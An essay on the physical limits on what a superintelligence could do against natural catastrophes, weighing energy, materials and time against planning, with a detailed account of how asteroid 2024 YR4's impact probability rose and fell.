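# Physical limits on what superior intelligence could do against natural catastrophes

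## What could limit a superintelligence facing a natural catastrophe?

Asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions could each kill a large part of humanity. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds, to end such dangers. It could do so where people lack knowledge and ingenuity, but the value of greater intelligence is much harder to judge where they lack energy, rockets or time. That value also differs a lot from one hazard to the next.

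At one extreme, suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit Earth in twenty years. Changing its speed by one centimetre per second would shift its position by about 6,300 kilometres over that time, roughly the radius of the Earth, though the asteroid's path around the Sun alters the exact figure. A very gentle push can therefore turn a hit into a near miss. Engineers have two decades to design a spacecraft, fly it, fail and try again, and better thinking helps at every step.

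Suppose a star a few thousand light years away has collapsed and sent a beam of gamma rays towards Earth. Astronomers might already have identified the star as a possible source of such a beam. But even a superintelligence could not learn that the star had collapsed before the radiation arrived, because the beam travels at the speed of light and no news can travel faster.

### Four hazards and two kinds of defence

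An asteroid impact happens when a rock orbiting the Sun hits Earth, typically at about 20 kilometres per second. A rock a few tens of metres across can wreck a city. One about ten kilometres across killed off the dinosaurs, largely because dust and soot blocked sunlight.

A supervolcanic eruption ejects at least about 10^15 kg (a trillion tonnes) of material. Ash buries the surrounding region, but the wider harm comes from sulphur gases, which form a haze high in the atmosphere that cools the planet for years and ruins harvests.

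In a geomagnetic reversal, Earth's magnetic poles swap places over centuries to millennia. The field does not vanish during the reversal, but it becomes much weaker, which lets more charged particles reach satellites and the upper atmosphere. A reversal is the slowest of the four hazards and probably the mildest for people on the ground, because the air stops most of the radiation.

A gamma-ray burst is a beam of high-energy radiation that lasts seconds to minutes and comes from a collapsing star or a merger of compact stars, such as neutron stars. If one hit Earth from close enough, it would destroy much of the ozone layer, and ordinary sunlight would then do damage for years.

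People can respond to these catastrophes through prevention or protection. Prevention stops the event, for example by making an asteroid miss or keeping a volcano from erupting. Protection reduces the harm, for example with stored food, shelters or radiation-tolerant satellites. People can sometimes protect themselves from a hazard they can't prevent. Nobody has a way to stop a gamma-ray burst, but the ozone loss would outlast the burst by years, which would give planners time to reduce the harm. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could "deal with" a supervolcano should therefore say whether they mean prevention or protection.

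### Superintelligence and the limiting factor

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes a more concrete standard, a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would also work perhaps ten times faster, doing a decade of a research field's thinking in about a year.

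A superintelligence could do an enormous but finite amount of thinking, so we shouldn't assume it would have perfect foresight. Genewein and colleagues stress that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Their theoretical ceiling is AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that no computer can run, and even AIXI has to learn about its surroundings from observations, with a limit on how much it can learn from each. Real systems may fall well short of AIXI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that an AI that keeps improving itself could stall because of its hardware or original design, long before it reached the limits of intelligence.

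A superintelligence would add planning, which here means all the knowledge, prediction, design and coordination that thought alone can supply. A defence against a natural catastrophe also needs materials, energy and time. Materials are matter in the right form and place, so they include factories and rockets as well as steel. Energy is what it takes to move, heat or cool something. Time includes the lead time between learning that an event will happen and the event itself, as well as the duration of any step that nobody can speed up.

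The limiting factor is the input whose shortage determines the outcome. It can be identified by increasing one of the four inputs while holding the other three fixed and checking whether the outcome changes. A thousand times more planning would not stop a gamma-ray burst from arriving, and more steel or power stations would not help because nobody would know when to use them. A century of warning would make much more possible, at least in protection, so time is the limiting factor in that case. For the asteroid due in twenty years, an extra decade would help and extra power stations would not, but a better design or a better estimate of the asteroid's mass might decide whether the mission works.

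Testing one input at a time can miss a shortage when two inputs are short together. If a defence requires a hundred times the world's rockets and fifty years of construction, and the event is ten years away, more rockets alone would change nothing and more years alone might change nothing. Both tests can therefore come back negative even though both inputs are short. In such a case, the test has to increase both inputs together.

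Planning, materials and time also have to be counted separately. A superintelligence could design a better rocket factory, which would produce more rockets after some years. If those rockets counted as planning, everything eventually would, and the question of what planning can achieve would be meaningless. The sensible rule is to count the design as planning, the finished factory as materials, and the years in between as time.

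### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, applied the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return on an input is the extra output gained from one more unit of it. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. He proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale.

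Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks what such a system could achieve would vary by task and depend on five constraints. He doesn't expect it to transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time, but he also rejects the idea that data and social obstacles would leave it with little to do.

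The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each depends on the last. A project can therefore have a minimum duration that no increase in intelligence will shorten. In asteroid defence, for example, a spacecraft needs months or years to reach its target, and the design of a second attempt may have to wait for the result of the first.

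Amodei's second constraint is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Planning alone cannot remove this constraint, because new observations require materials for instruments and time to watch. For example, a superintelligence could not work out the orbit of an asteroid that no telescope had seen. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns where reliable information runs out, and that new information has to come through sensors, satellites and telescopes.

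The third limit, intrinsic complexity, differs from the others because it limits planning itself. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a rate that depends on the system. Cutting the initial error by a factor of k therefore extends the forecast by only ln(k)/λ, so measuring a thousand times more accurately extends it only three times as much as measuring ten times more accurately.

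Better models and far more satellites have improved weather forecasts only slowly. According to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026), a seven-day forecast is now about as accurate as a five-day forecast was around 2000, and most of the improvement came from satellites. Asteroids are easier to predict because their paths depend almost entirely on gravity, and good tracking can establish most orbits for decades ahead. It is harder to say how far the limits on weather forecasting also apply to predicting when a volcano will erupt.

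The fourth item, constraints from humans such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, fits the four inputs least well. Part of it is coordination, which is planning. The rest is consent, which a system that does what its users intend and respects the law can seek but cannot produce on its own. In practice, human constraints mostly cause delay.

The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and, as Amodei puts it, "Pudding does not unstir." Such laws set a minimum on the energy or time that a task requires, whoever plans it.

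At least four of the five headings involve time in some form, a first hint that time may be an important limit. The list deserves only moderate weight because Amodei calls it a guess and drew it up for fields such as medicine and economic development over five to ten years, not for natural catastrophes.

Amodei's most useful point for natural hazards is that constraints that are hard in the short run can soften later, because intelligence can work on the constraints themselves. Researchers might replace slow animal experiments with a laboratory method, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first and then to find more and more ways around the obstacles, though physical laws remain fixed. In medicine, people die during such a delay, but later patients still benefit from the work. A natural catastrophe happens at a particular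 time, even if nobody knows when, and a constraint that softens after that is too late to help. The factors that limit a response to an asteroid can therefore differ depending on whether it is fifty years or five years away.

Some LessWrong commenters on *Machines of Loving Grace* thought Amodei conceded too much to the obstacles and objected that he imagined systems only somewhat smarter than the best humans. One did not see how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks would remain after more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another expected capable robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. These objections are fair for some items on the list and irrelevant to others, and we need numerical estimates to tell which.

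### Yardsticks

Three quantities give a sense of what humanity can currently bring to bear.

| Quantity, 2025 | Amount | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| World energy supply | 600 exajoules | 6.0 × 10^20 J, or 19 terawatts on average |
| World electricity demand | 31,779 terawatt-hours | 1.1 × 10^20 J, or 3.6 terawatts on average |
| Payload launched to orbit | 3,194 tonnes | 3.2 × 10^6 kg, or about 9 tonnes a day |

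The energy total comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). It covers commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, but not firewood that households gather for themselves. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the total. Roughly two-thirds of the total ends up as waste heat without doing anything useful. The electricity figure is an estimate by the think tank Ember, reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Much of that electricity comes from fuels already counted in the first row, so adding the two rows would count some energy twice.

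*Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, shows 2025 as the record year for launches, with about 7% of all the payload mass ever launched. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* gives a lower figure for the same year, 2,712 tonnes, which includes some estimated masses. The difference hardly matters when a proposed defence needs a thousand or a million times as much. It matters more that most of this mass went into low Earth orbit, because the same rockets could send only a fraction of it to an asteroid.

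### Absolute limits and present shortages

Launch capacity is an example of a present shortage. By mid-2026 only 12 countries had shown they could put an object into orbit, and the United States alone made 55% of the launches in 2025, by the OECD's count. Physics has little to do with this shortage. A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 million joules more energy than it has on the ground. For all the payload launched in 2025, that comes to around 10^14 J, which the world's energy system supplies in five to six seconds. Rockets burn many times that amount, since most of what they lift is their own propellant, but this is still a tiny share of the world's yearly energy supply. The world is short of rockets, launch pads and the factories that make them. People can build more, and a superintelligence could presumably help them do it faster.

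Absolute limits hold no matter how much a superintelligence builds. One is the speed of light, which means that no signal emitted when a gamma-ray burst occurs can reach Earth before the burst's radiation does. Another is conservation of energy. Accelerating a mass from rest to a given speed takes at least the kinetic energy it will have at that speed, however well designed the machine is.

Waste heat is a less obvious limit on energy use. All the energy people use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet can shed only by radiating it into space, and that requires a higher temperature. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines the "Kelvin Limit" as the point where this added heat brings the surface to 100 °C. A rough radiation balance that ignores greenhouse gases puts that point at about 23,000 times present energy use, but dangerous warming would begin far earlier. The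 limit applies to sources that add new heat, such as fusion and fossil fuels, even if the fuel is free and unlimited.

One optimistic commenter on LessWrong expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035, provided that AI overtook the best human experts in 2027 and whoever was in charge went as fast as possible. That much power is over a million times the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so almost all of it would have to be produced and used away from Earth. The same commenter put the output of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures all of a star's light, at 10^15 times current energy production, but the Sun's entire output is only about 2 × 10^13 times current production. Optimists may be right that a shortage of power plants can be overcome, but building more would not increase the Sun's output or the area from which Earth can radiate heat.

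Heat diffusion shows how one problem can involve both an absolute limit and a shortage. The time heat needs to pass through solid rock is roughly the distance squared divided by the rock's thermal diffusivity, which is about 10^-6 square metres per second. That gives about three years for ten metres and about 30,000 years for a kilometre.

An engineer who wants to cool a large body of hot rock cannot change the rock's thermal diffusivity, but can shorten the distance heat has to travel by drilling more holes. With holes ten metres apart instead of a kilometre apart, the rock cools ten thousand times faster, but this takes ten thousand times as many holes. As long as the heat moves by conduction alone, the number of holes multiplied by the waiting time stays the same. A superintelligence could design cheaper drills and choose the best balance between holes and waiting time, but it could not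 reduce one without increasing the other.

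## Why is superior intelligence expected to end natural risks?

People who expect a superintelligence to end natural risks usually say so in a sentence or two, on the way to some other subject. None of them sets out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Natural hazards are engineering problems. For each one, some physically possible action would stop the event or make it survivable.
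2. What limits such engineering is knowledge and design.
3. A superintelligence would supply the missing knowledge and design.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would remove the hazards.

The conclusion follows only if premise 2 is read strongly, to mean either that knowledge and design are the only things missing, or that enough of them will produce whatever else is missing (rockets, drills, power stations) before the event happens. If premise 2 means only that better designs would help, it is surely true, but then we can conclude only that a superintelligence would help.

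### Bostrom's claim and state risks

Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this conclusion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that risks from nature would be "virtually eliminated", because a superintelligence could counter most of them or at least make them non-existential, for instance by settling space. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

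Bostrom's claim covers only existential risks, so it could be true even if supervolcanoes still erupted. An eruption that killed a billion people would not count as existential if civilisation could recover. His examples are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. A few pages later he includes gamma-ray bursts in a list of natural dangers but gives no countermeasure for them, and neither passage mentions geomagnetic reversals.

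That later list illustrates what Bostrom calls state risks. A state risk builds up the longer one stays in a certain condition, like a soldier's risk of being shot while his head is above the parapet. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids as an example: if nobody deflects them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from a transition and ends with it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, because running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

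If the chance of a catastrophe is a constant r per year, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt when rt is small. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, the risk is 0.01% over a century but 63% over a million years. Cutting the yearly rate to a tenth would reduce the million-year risk to under 10%. A superintelligence could therefore do a lot of good without stopping every asteroid, if it lowered the rate and kept it low. However, a risk can be a state risk even if no one can lower its rate.

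Bostrom comes closest to a general argument with his "technological completion conjecture". He suggests that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture includes no dates, so it doesn't show that people could deflect an asteroid due in ten years. Bostrom accepts elsewhere in the chapter that if a problem has to be solved by learning from experience, the time available may matter more than the intelligence of the learners. Supervolcanic eruptions might be such a problem, since they are so rare that no scientist has observed one.

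McAleese (2022) repeats the claim for asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He says an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people intend, could reduce or eliminate these risks by devising protective technologies or by settling space so that civilisation would outlast the Earth. He cites Bostrom's book for this, so it shouldn't count as an independent argument. He doesn't say what the protective technologies would be.

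McAleese also writes that an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. But the definition McAleese uses is Bostrom's, which doesn't mention energy, rockets or time, so it takes a separate argument to show that a much smarter system would be powerful enough.

*Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds that a superintelligence might notice cosmic dangers that people cannot conceive of. A dog in Hiroshima in August 1945 could not have understood the atomic bomb, and people may be equally unable to understand some natural hazard. This is possible, but defending against a danger takes more than noticing it.

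### How little of Bostrom's later case depends on natural hazards

Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when launching a superintelligence would best serve people who are already alive. He writes that an aligned system could do much to protect humanity against global threats by advising on world-scale decisions, helping to avoid war, and countering new bioweapons or other emerging dangers. He doesn't name any natural hazards in that passage.

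His main case rests on disease and ageing. In the simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, so their death rate is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year. If life is equally good before and after, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if the chance that the AI kills everyone is below 1 − m₁/m₀, or about 97%.

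Natural catastrophes have little effect on the threshold. If the superintelligence cures ageing but does nothing about asteroids, volcanoes and stars, then on Ord's estimate m₁ rises by one in a million per year, and the threshold falls from 97.143% to 97.139%. Ord counts only existential catastrophes, so smaller disasters would add some deaths, but even a figure a hundred times larger would lower the threshold by only 0.4 percentage points.

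The paper's conclusions would therefore barely change if a superintelligence turned out to be useless against natural hazards, so they aren't evidence that it would be useful. In the 2014 chapter, Bostrom mostly counted all future generations as well, which makes extinction far worse than the loss of the people now alive. Even so, he called the existential risks from nature comparatively small over the relevant timescales.

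### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often argues that human power comes from intelligence. His essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI, calls brain tissue "some of the most powerful stuff in the known universe". Five million years ago, the ruling predators had teeth, claws and strong muscles, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Human ancestors had few such weapons or defenses, but their descendants came to dominate all of these animals by thinking.

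*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions this link. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects the difference between a superintelligence and us to be like that between us and a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if it is more like that between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, but neither animal can prevent or end a drought.

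One reply from the reading group's discussion is that human intelligence crossed a threshold above which people could pass on what they learned and build up knowledge over generations. Elephants can do this far less. A superintelligence would start well above that threshold, with access to all of humanity's written knowledge. I think this answers the elephant objection fairly well, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's picture.

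A person living 20,000 years ago had much the same brain as we do but could do nothing about any of the four hazards. People today can at least track asteroids and send spacecraft to them. Accumulated knowledge, which counts as planning, explains part of the difference. The rest comes from mines, factories and a far larger population, all of which took thousands of years to build up. Intelligence was necessary throughout, but what it could achieve depended on this slow buildup.

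Bostrom, however, imagines a superintelligence that can act as well as think. The "superpowers" he considers include technology research and economic productivity, and he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system with these two could earn money and direct the construction of whatever it designed. The argument then requires only that the system could get factories built in time, rather than do without them.

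Another of Bostrom's ideas, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, is in tension with the premise that knowledge and design are the limit. He thinks that a patient, internally coordinated power with no opponents could take over much of the reachable universe with no more intelligence than humans already have. If so, that intelligence is probably also enough to deal with most natural hazards eventually. The limits would then be coordination and time, and greater intelligence would mainly help people act faster.

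### Is there much more intelligence to be had?

In a series of posts in March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, meaning that a mind can only get so much out of the information it has. He compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which achieves little once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet thinks smart humans are not quite at the bound. Machines would also have greater speed and memory, but he argues that people can mostly get these from external tools.

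Mathematics offers evidence against the view that the ceiling on intelligence is close. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years, and the solution required no new measurements of the world. Chollet could attribute such results to speed and memory rather than greater intelligence, but the distinction hardly matters for natural hazards. A million fast copies of an excellent engineer would add an enormous amount of planning even if none were smarter than the original.

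Chollet's view is more convincing for prediction. Given the same telescope observations, a superintelligence would probably calculate an asteroid's orbit only slightly more accurately than existing software, because most of the remaining error comes from the measurements. Another month of observations might improve the calculation much more.

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to make itself smarter. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, the gains could compound, and a modest initial advantage could become a very large one. He treats the size of these gains as an open problem. Even if they are huge, they are gains in intelligence, and we can't infer from them how much more rock a smarter system could move, or how much sooner.

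### Problems that may have no good solution

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft philosophy chapter, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, as the very different abilities of bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees suggest, and that more of it helps only if it is the right kind for the task. Enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman wisdom or creativity would solve any particular problem. They assume that some solution is effective, morally acceptable, affordable and quick enough to carry out, but there may be none.

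The chapter is mainly about climate change and poverty, which are hard to solve partly because many people would have to act against their short-term interests. Natural hazards are easier in this respect, since nobody profits from an asteroid impact and an asteroid cannot evade a spacecraft. Some of the chapter's scepticism is about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, which has no bearing on what one could do if it existed. The chapter's demand for specifics is still fair, because "protective technologies" could mean a spacecraft that engineers could launch this decade or a machine that would need more energy than civilisation produces.

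### The reply from routes nobody has seen

Defenders of the argument can answer that it is too early to expect specifics. A superintelligence that did many times more intellectual work on a hazard than civilisation has ever done might find a solution that no human has thought of. If people can't see a solution today, that only shows that none is obvious to them.

History gives this reply some support. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 to introduce the idea of a century's progress in a decade. They include the theory of computation, radar, satellites and the atomic bomb. An astronomer asked in 1925 how to protect the Earth from an asteroid had none of these to work with and might reasonably have said it was impossible, an answer that would have been badly wrong within a lifetime.

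However, the century's discoveries left some limits unchanged. Physicists in 1925 already knew that energy is conserved and that no signal travels faster than light, and both rules still hold. Any new method of cooling a magma chamber would still have to remove the heat, and any new method of moving an asteroid would still have to change its momentum. Extra thinking will not reduce the minimum energy or time a task requires, so it is reasonable to hope for new methods where that minimum is small, but not where it is enormous.

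### Which premise each hazard tests

Asteroid impacts are the most favourable case for the argument, because a small push can deflect an asteroid if it comes early enough. But premise 2, that knowledge and design are the limit, may not hold if astronomers find the asteroid late, since there could then be too little time and too few rockets to deflect it.

Premise 1, that the hazard is an engineering problem, may not hold for preventing supervolcanic eruptions. The heat and pressure lie under kilometres of rock, and it is unclear whether any feasible amount of drilling could make a difference.

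A geomagnetic reversal is slow enough to give engineers plenty of time to think. It tests premise 2 again, but this time engineers might lack the materials and energy to replace a planet's magnetic field.

Gamma-ray bursts test premise 3, that a superintelligence can supply the missing knowledge, because no warning can outrun the burst.

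## Can a dangerous asteroid be found early enough?

A small push can make an asteroid miss the Earth only if it comes years in advance, so asteroid defence starts with finding the asteroid and calculating its path. A superintelligence would be extremely good at the calculations, but much of the work is collecting light from very faint objects, which requires telescopes.

### From moving dots to an orbit

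Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software looks for dots that move against the stars. The survey team sends their positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects such measurements from around the world. The centre lists possible new asteroids so that other observatories can look for them before they fade.

Six numbers define an orbit, and each image provides two measurements, the asteroid's vertical and horizontal position on the sky. Three images are therefore enough in principle. But images taken within a few hours of each other barely constrain the asteroid's distance, so a wide range of orbits fits them. Analysts calculate the orbit that fits best and the range of others that fit almost as well.

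An error in the orbital period usually matters most, because it grows with each orbit. An asteroid with a four-year period might cross Earth's path at 38 kilometres per second. If analysts have its period wrong by one hour, after two orbits it will be about 270,000 kilometres from where they expect it, or two-thirds of the distance to the Moon. To tell a hit from a miss, they need to know the period to within a few minutes.

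### Why the impact probability of 2024 YR4 rose before it fell

On 27 December 2024, the ATLAS survey telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. It had passed Earth two days earlier, at about twice the Moon's distance, and had only just moved out of the daytime sky. According to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, ATLAS reported four positions within about three hours. Over the next 12 hours, observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia added more, and another survey found the asteroid in images it had taken the day before.

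*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025), reports that monitoring systems in the United States and Europe soon estimated a roughly 0.05% chance that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate then rose for seven weeks, although the asteroid was always on course to miss.

The asteroid's possible positions on the day of the possible impact form a long, thin strip with the Earth on it. The impact probability is the share of the strip that the Earth covers, with likelier positions counting for more. New observations shorten the strip. While the Earth is still on it, it covers a larger share, so the probability rises. Once the strip no longer reaches the Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing.

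If the strip has a spread of σ (one standard deviation), its centre lies a distance d from the Earth, and the Earth covers a width w, then the probability is roughly

p ≈ w / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/2σ²).

If the best estimate of an asteroid's miss distance, d, stays fixed, the calculated probability of impact, p, rises as the uncertainty in that estimate, σ, shrinks. It peaks at 0.24 w/d when σ equals d, where w is the width of the target, and then falls rapidly. For 2024 YR4, d turned out to be about 280,000 kilometres. Earth's gravity widens the target to about 17,000 kilometres, which gives a peak of 1.5%. The real peak was about twice as high because the best estimate shifted as data came in and was closer to Earth for a time.

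In mid-January 2025, the orbit specialist Davide Farnocchia calculated a 70% chance that the estimated probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth would pass 1%, which it did on 27 January. The asteroid was fading, so observers needed ever larger telescopes, and a full Moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. The European Space Agency's estimate reached 2.8%, and observations by the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it the next day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). By 24 February the probability was 0.004%, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025).

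The strip had moved off the Earth but still covered the Moon, so a lunar impact was still possible. NASA put the chance at 1.7% in February 2025, and data from that spring raised it to 4.3%, as Universe Today reported. By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that observations with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) in February 2026 cut the uncertainty more than thirtyfold. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres, and it cannot hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

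The episode was a success, but only narrowly. If the asteroid had faded from view before observers ruled out an impact on Earth, they could not have seen it again from the ground until 2028, four years before the possible impact. A radar specialist told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have settled the question early. The delays came from waiting for more data, since the calculations kept up with the data throughout.

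### How many asteroids are still missing

*From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives recent estimates of the share that surveys have found.

| Diameter | Share found | Typical time between impacts | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | More than 95% | 100,000 to 1 million years | Global |
| 140 m to 1 km | About 40% | About 10,000 years | Regional to continental |
| 45 to 140 m | About 10% | Decades to centuries (all sizes under 140 m) | A city |

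Other estimates differ somewhat. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids over a kilometre, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 over 140 metres, with about 14,000 left. That means about 95% of those over a kilometre and 45% of those over 140 metres have been found. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites older figures of 88% and 38%. Researchers have to infer the total from what surveys find and what they tend to miss. They usually estimate size from brightness, but a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

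The undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits much like those of the known ones, as *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) argues. A superintelligence could therefore estimate very well how many of them will hit Earth over a million years, but it could not work out where any particular one is now.

### What Rubin and NEO Surveyor should add

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has an 8.4-metre mirror and an unusually wide field of view. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that its ten-year survey will find about 127,000 near-Earth objects, including 72% of all those over 140 metres across. Astronomers knew of 43,112 near-Earth asteroids in November 2026, by ESA's count.

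Small asteroids will remain hard to find. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulated asteroids on course to hit the Earth. In the simulation, Rubin discovered 80% of those over 140 metres but only 14% of all the asteroids, most of which were much smaller.

NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, should help find asteroids that Rubin has difficulty detecting. It will detect their heat, so dark asteroids will be easier to find, and it will observe closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. NASA designed it to find about two-thirds of the asteroids over 140 metres within five years. Borzych gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the spacecraft was still in development, with its sunshade ready.

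More telescopes would speed up the search, but only to a point. The Earth overtakes an asteroid with an orbital period of 1.05 years only about once every 21 years. For much of the time in between, the asteroid is far away, often behind the Sun.

### Old images and new photons

Better analysis can find asteroids that telescopes have photographed but nobody has noticed. In 2024 the Asteroid Institute, part of the B612 Foundation, announced about 27,500 candidate asteroids that its software had found by linking dots in archived images from different nights. Fewer than 1% of them were near-Earth asteroids. The Hubble Asteroid Hunter project used volunteers and machine learning to search about 37,000 archived Hubble images, and found 1,701 asteroid trails, of which 1,031 matched no known object.

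Software can also add up many images along an object's guessed path, revealing moving objects too faint to see in any single image. *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources* (2025) used this method to detect 138 new asteroids, some only about ten metres across, in images that JWST had taken to study a star. A superintelligence could search every image archive in the world this way, which may be its most useful early contribution to asteroid detection.

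Old images can also settle whether a known asteroid is dangerous. In 2004 the asteroid Apophis briefly had an impact probability of almost 3%, until astronomers found it in images from three months before its discovery. For 2024 YR4, Micheli and colleagues searched images from 2012, 2016 and 2020 and found nothing they could use. The most promising frame, from August 2016, would have shown at best a very faint streak, and the asteroid's image may have fallen in the gap between two detector chips. The B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* describes another, algorithmic search for the orbits that would have led to an impact.

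A year later, *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on pre-discovery images, identified possible sightings in a different 2016 archive. If the sightings are real, a faster searcher might have ended the alarm weeks earlier. But no searcher, however intelligent, can find an asteroid in an image if its light fell in a gap between the camera's detector chips.

The amount of light sets a similar limit. A 50-metre asteroid reflects 1/400 as much light as an equally dark one a kilometre across, so it has to be roughly 20 times closer for the same telescope to detect it. When JWST observed 2024 YR4 in 2026, only about one photon per second from the asteroid reached the mirror in the wavelengths the camera recorded. Combining images helps only slowly because random noise falls with the square root of their number, so a hundred images reveal objects about ten times fainter than one image does.

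Telescopes may capture no useful images of asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. The 20-metre asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured over 1,500 people came from that direction, and nobody detected it beforehand.

### Keyholes, sunlight and chaos

Even a well-observed orbit eventually becomes uncertain, mainly because the gravity of planets bends an asteroid's path and changes its orbital period during close encounters. A flyby in 2024 shortened the orbital period of asteroid 2024 YR4 from 4.05 years to almost exactly four, so it returns to Earth's neighbourhood in 2028 and 2032.

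A gravitational keyhole is a small region near a planet where the planet's pull would change a passing asteroid's orbit so that it hits the planet on a later return. Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface in April 2029. Astronomers once worried that it might pass through a keyhole about 600 metres wide and hit the Earth in 2036, but later measurements ruled this out. Paths spread across the keyhole would have spread across the Earth's width of 12,700 kilometres by 2036, so the flyby would have magnified small differences in position about 20,000 times.

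Sunlight adds an uncertainty that builds up slowly. A rotating asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives off the heat a little later, after its warm side has turned, and this radiation pushes the asteroid very slightly. The push, called the Yarkovsky effect, shrinks the orbit of Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across, by some 284 metres a year. The resulting shift in Bennu's position along its orbit grows with the square of time, from about 160 kilometres after 12 years to 11,000 kilometres, nearly the width of the Earth, after a century.

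The Yarkovsky effect, a small push from the heat an asteroid radiates, depends on the asteroid's spin, mass and surface, so analysts need either years of tracking or a close look to estimate it. Bennu's path is well understood because astronomers tracked it by radar and a spacecraft orbited it. Over a few years the effect is often negligible. De Wit and colleagues found that it added only 5% to the uncertainty for 2024 YR4 in 2032.

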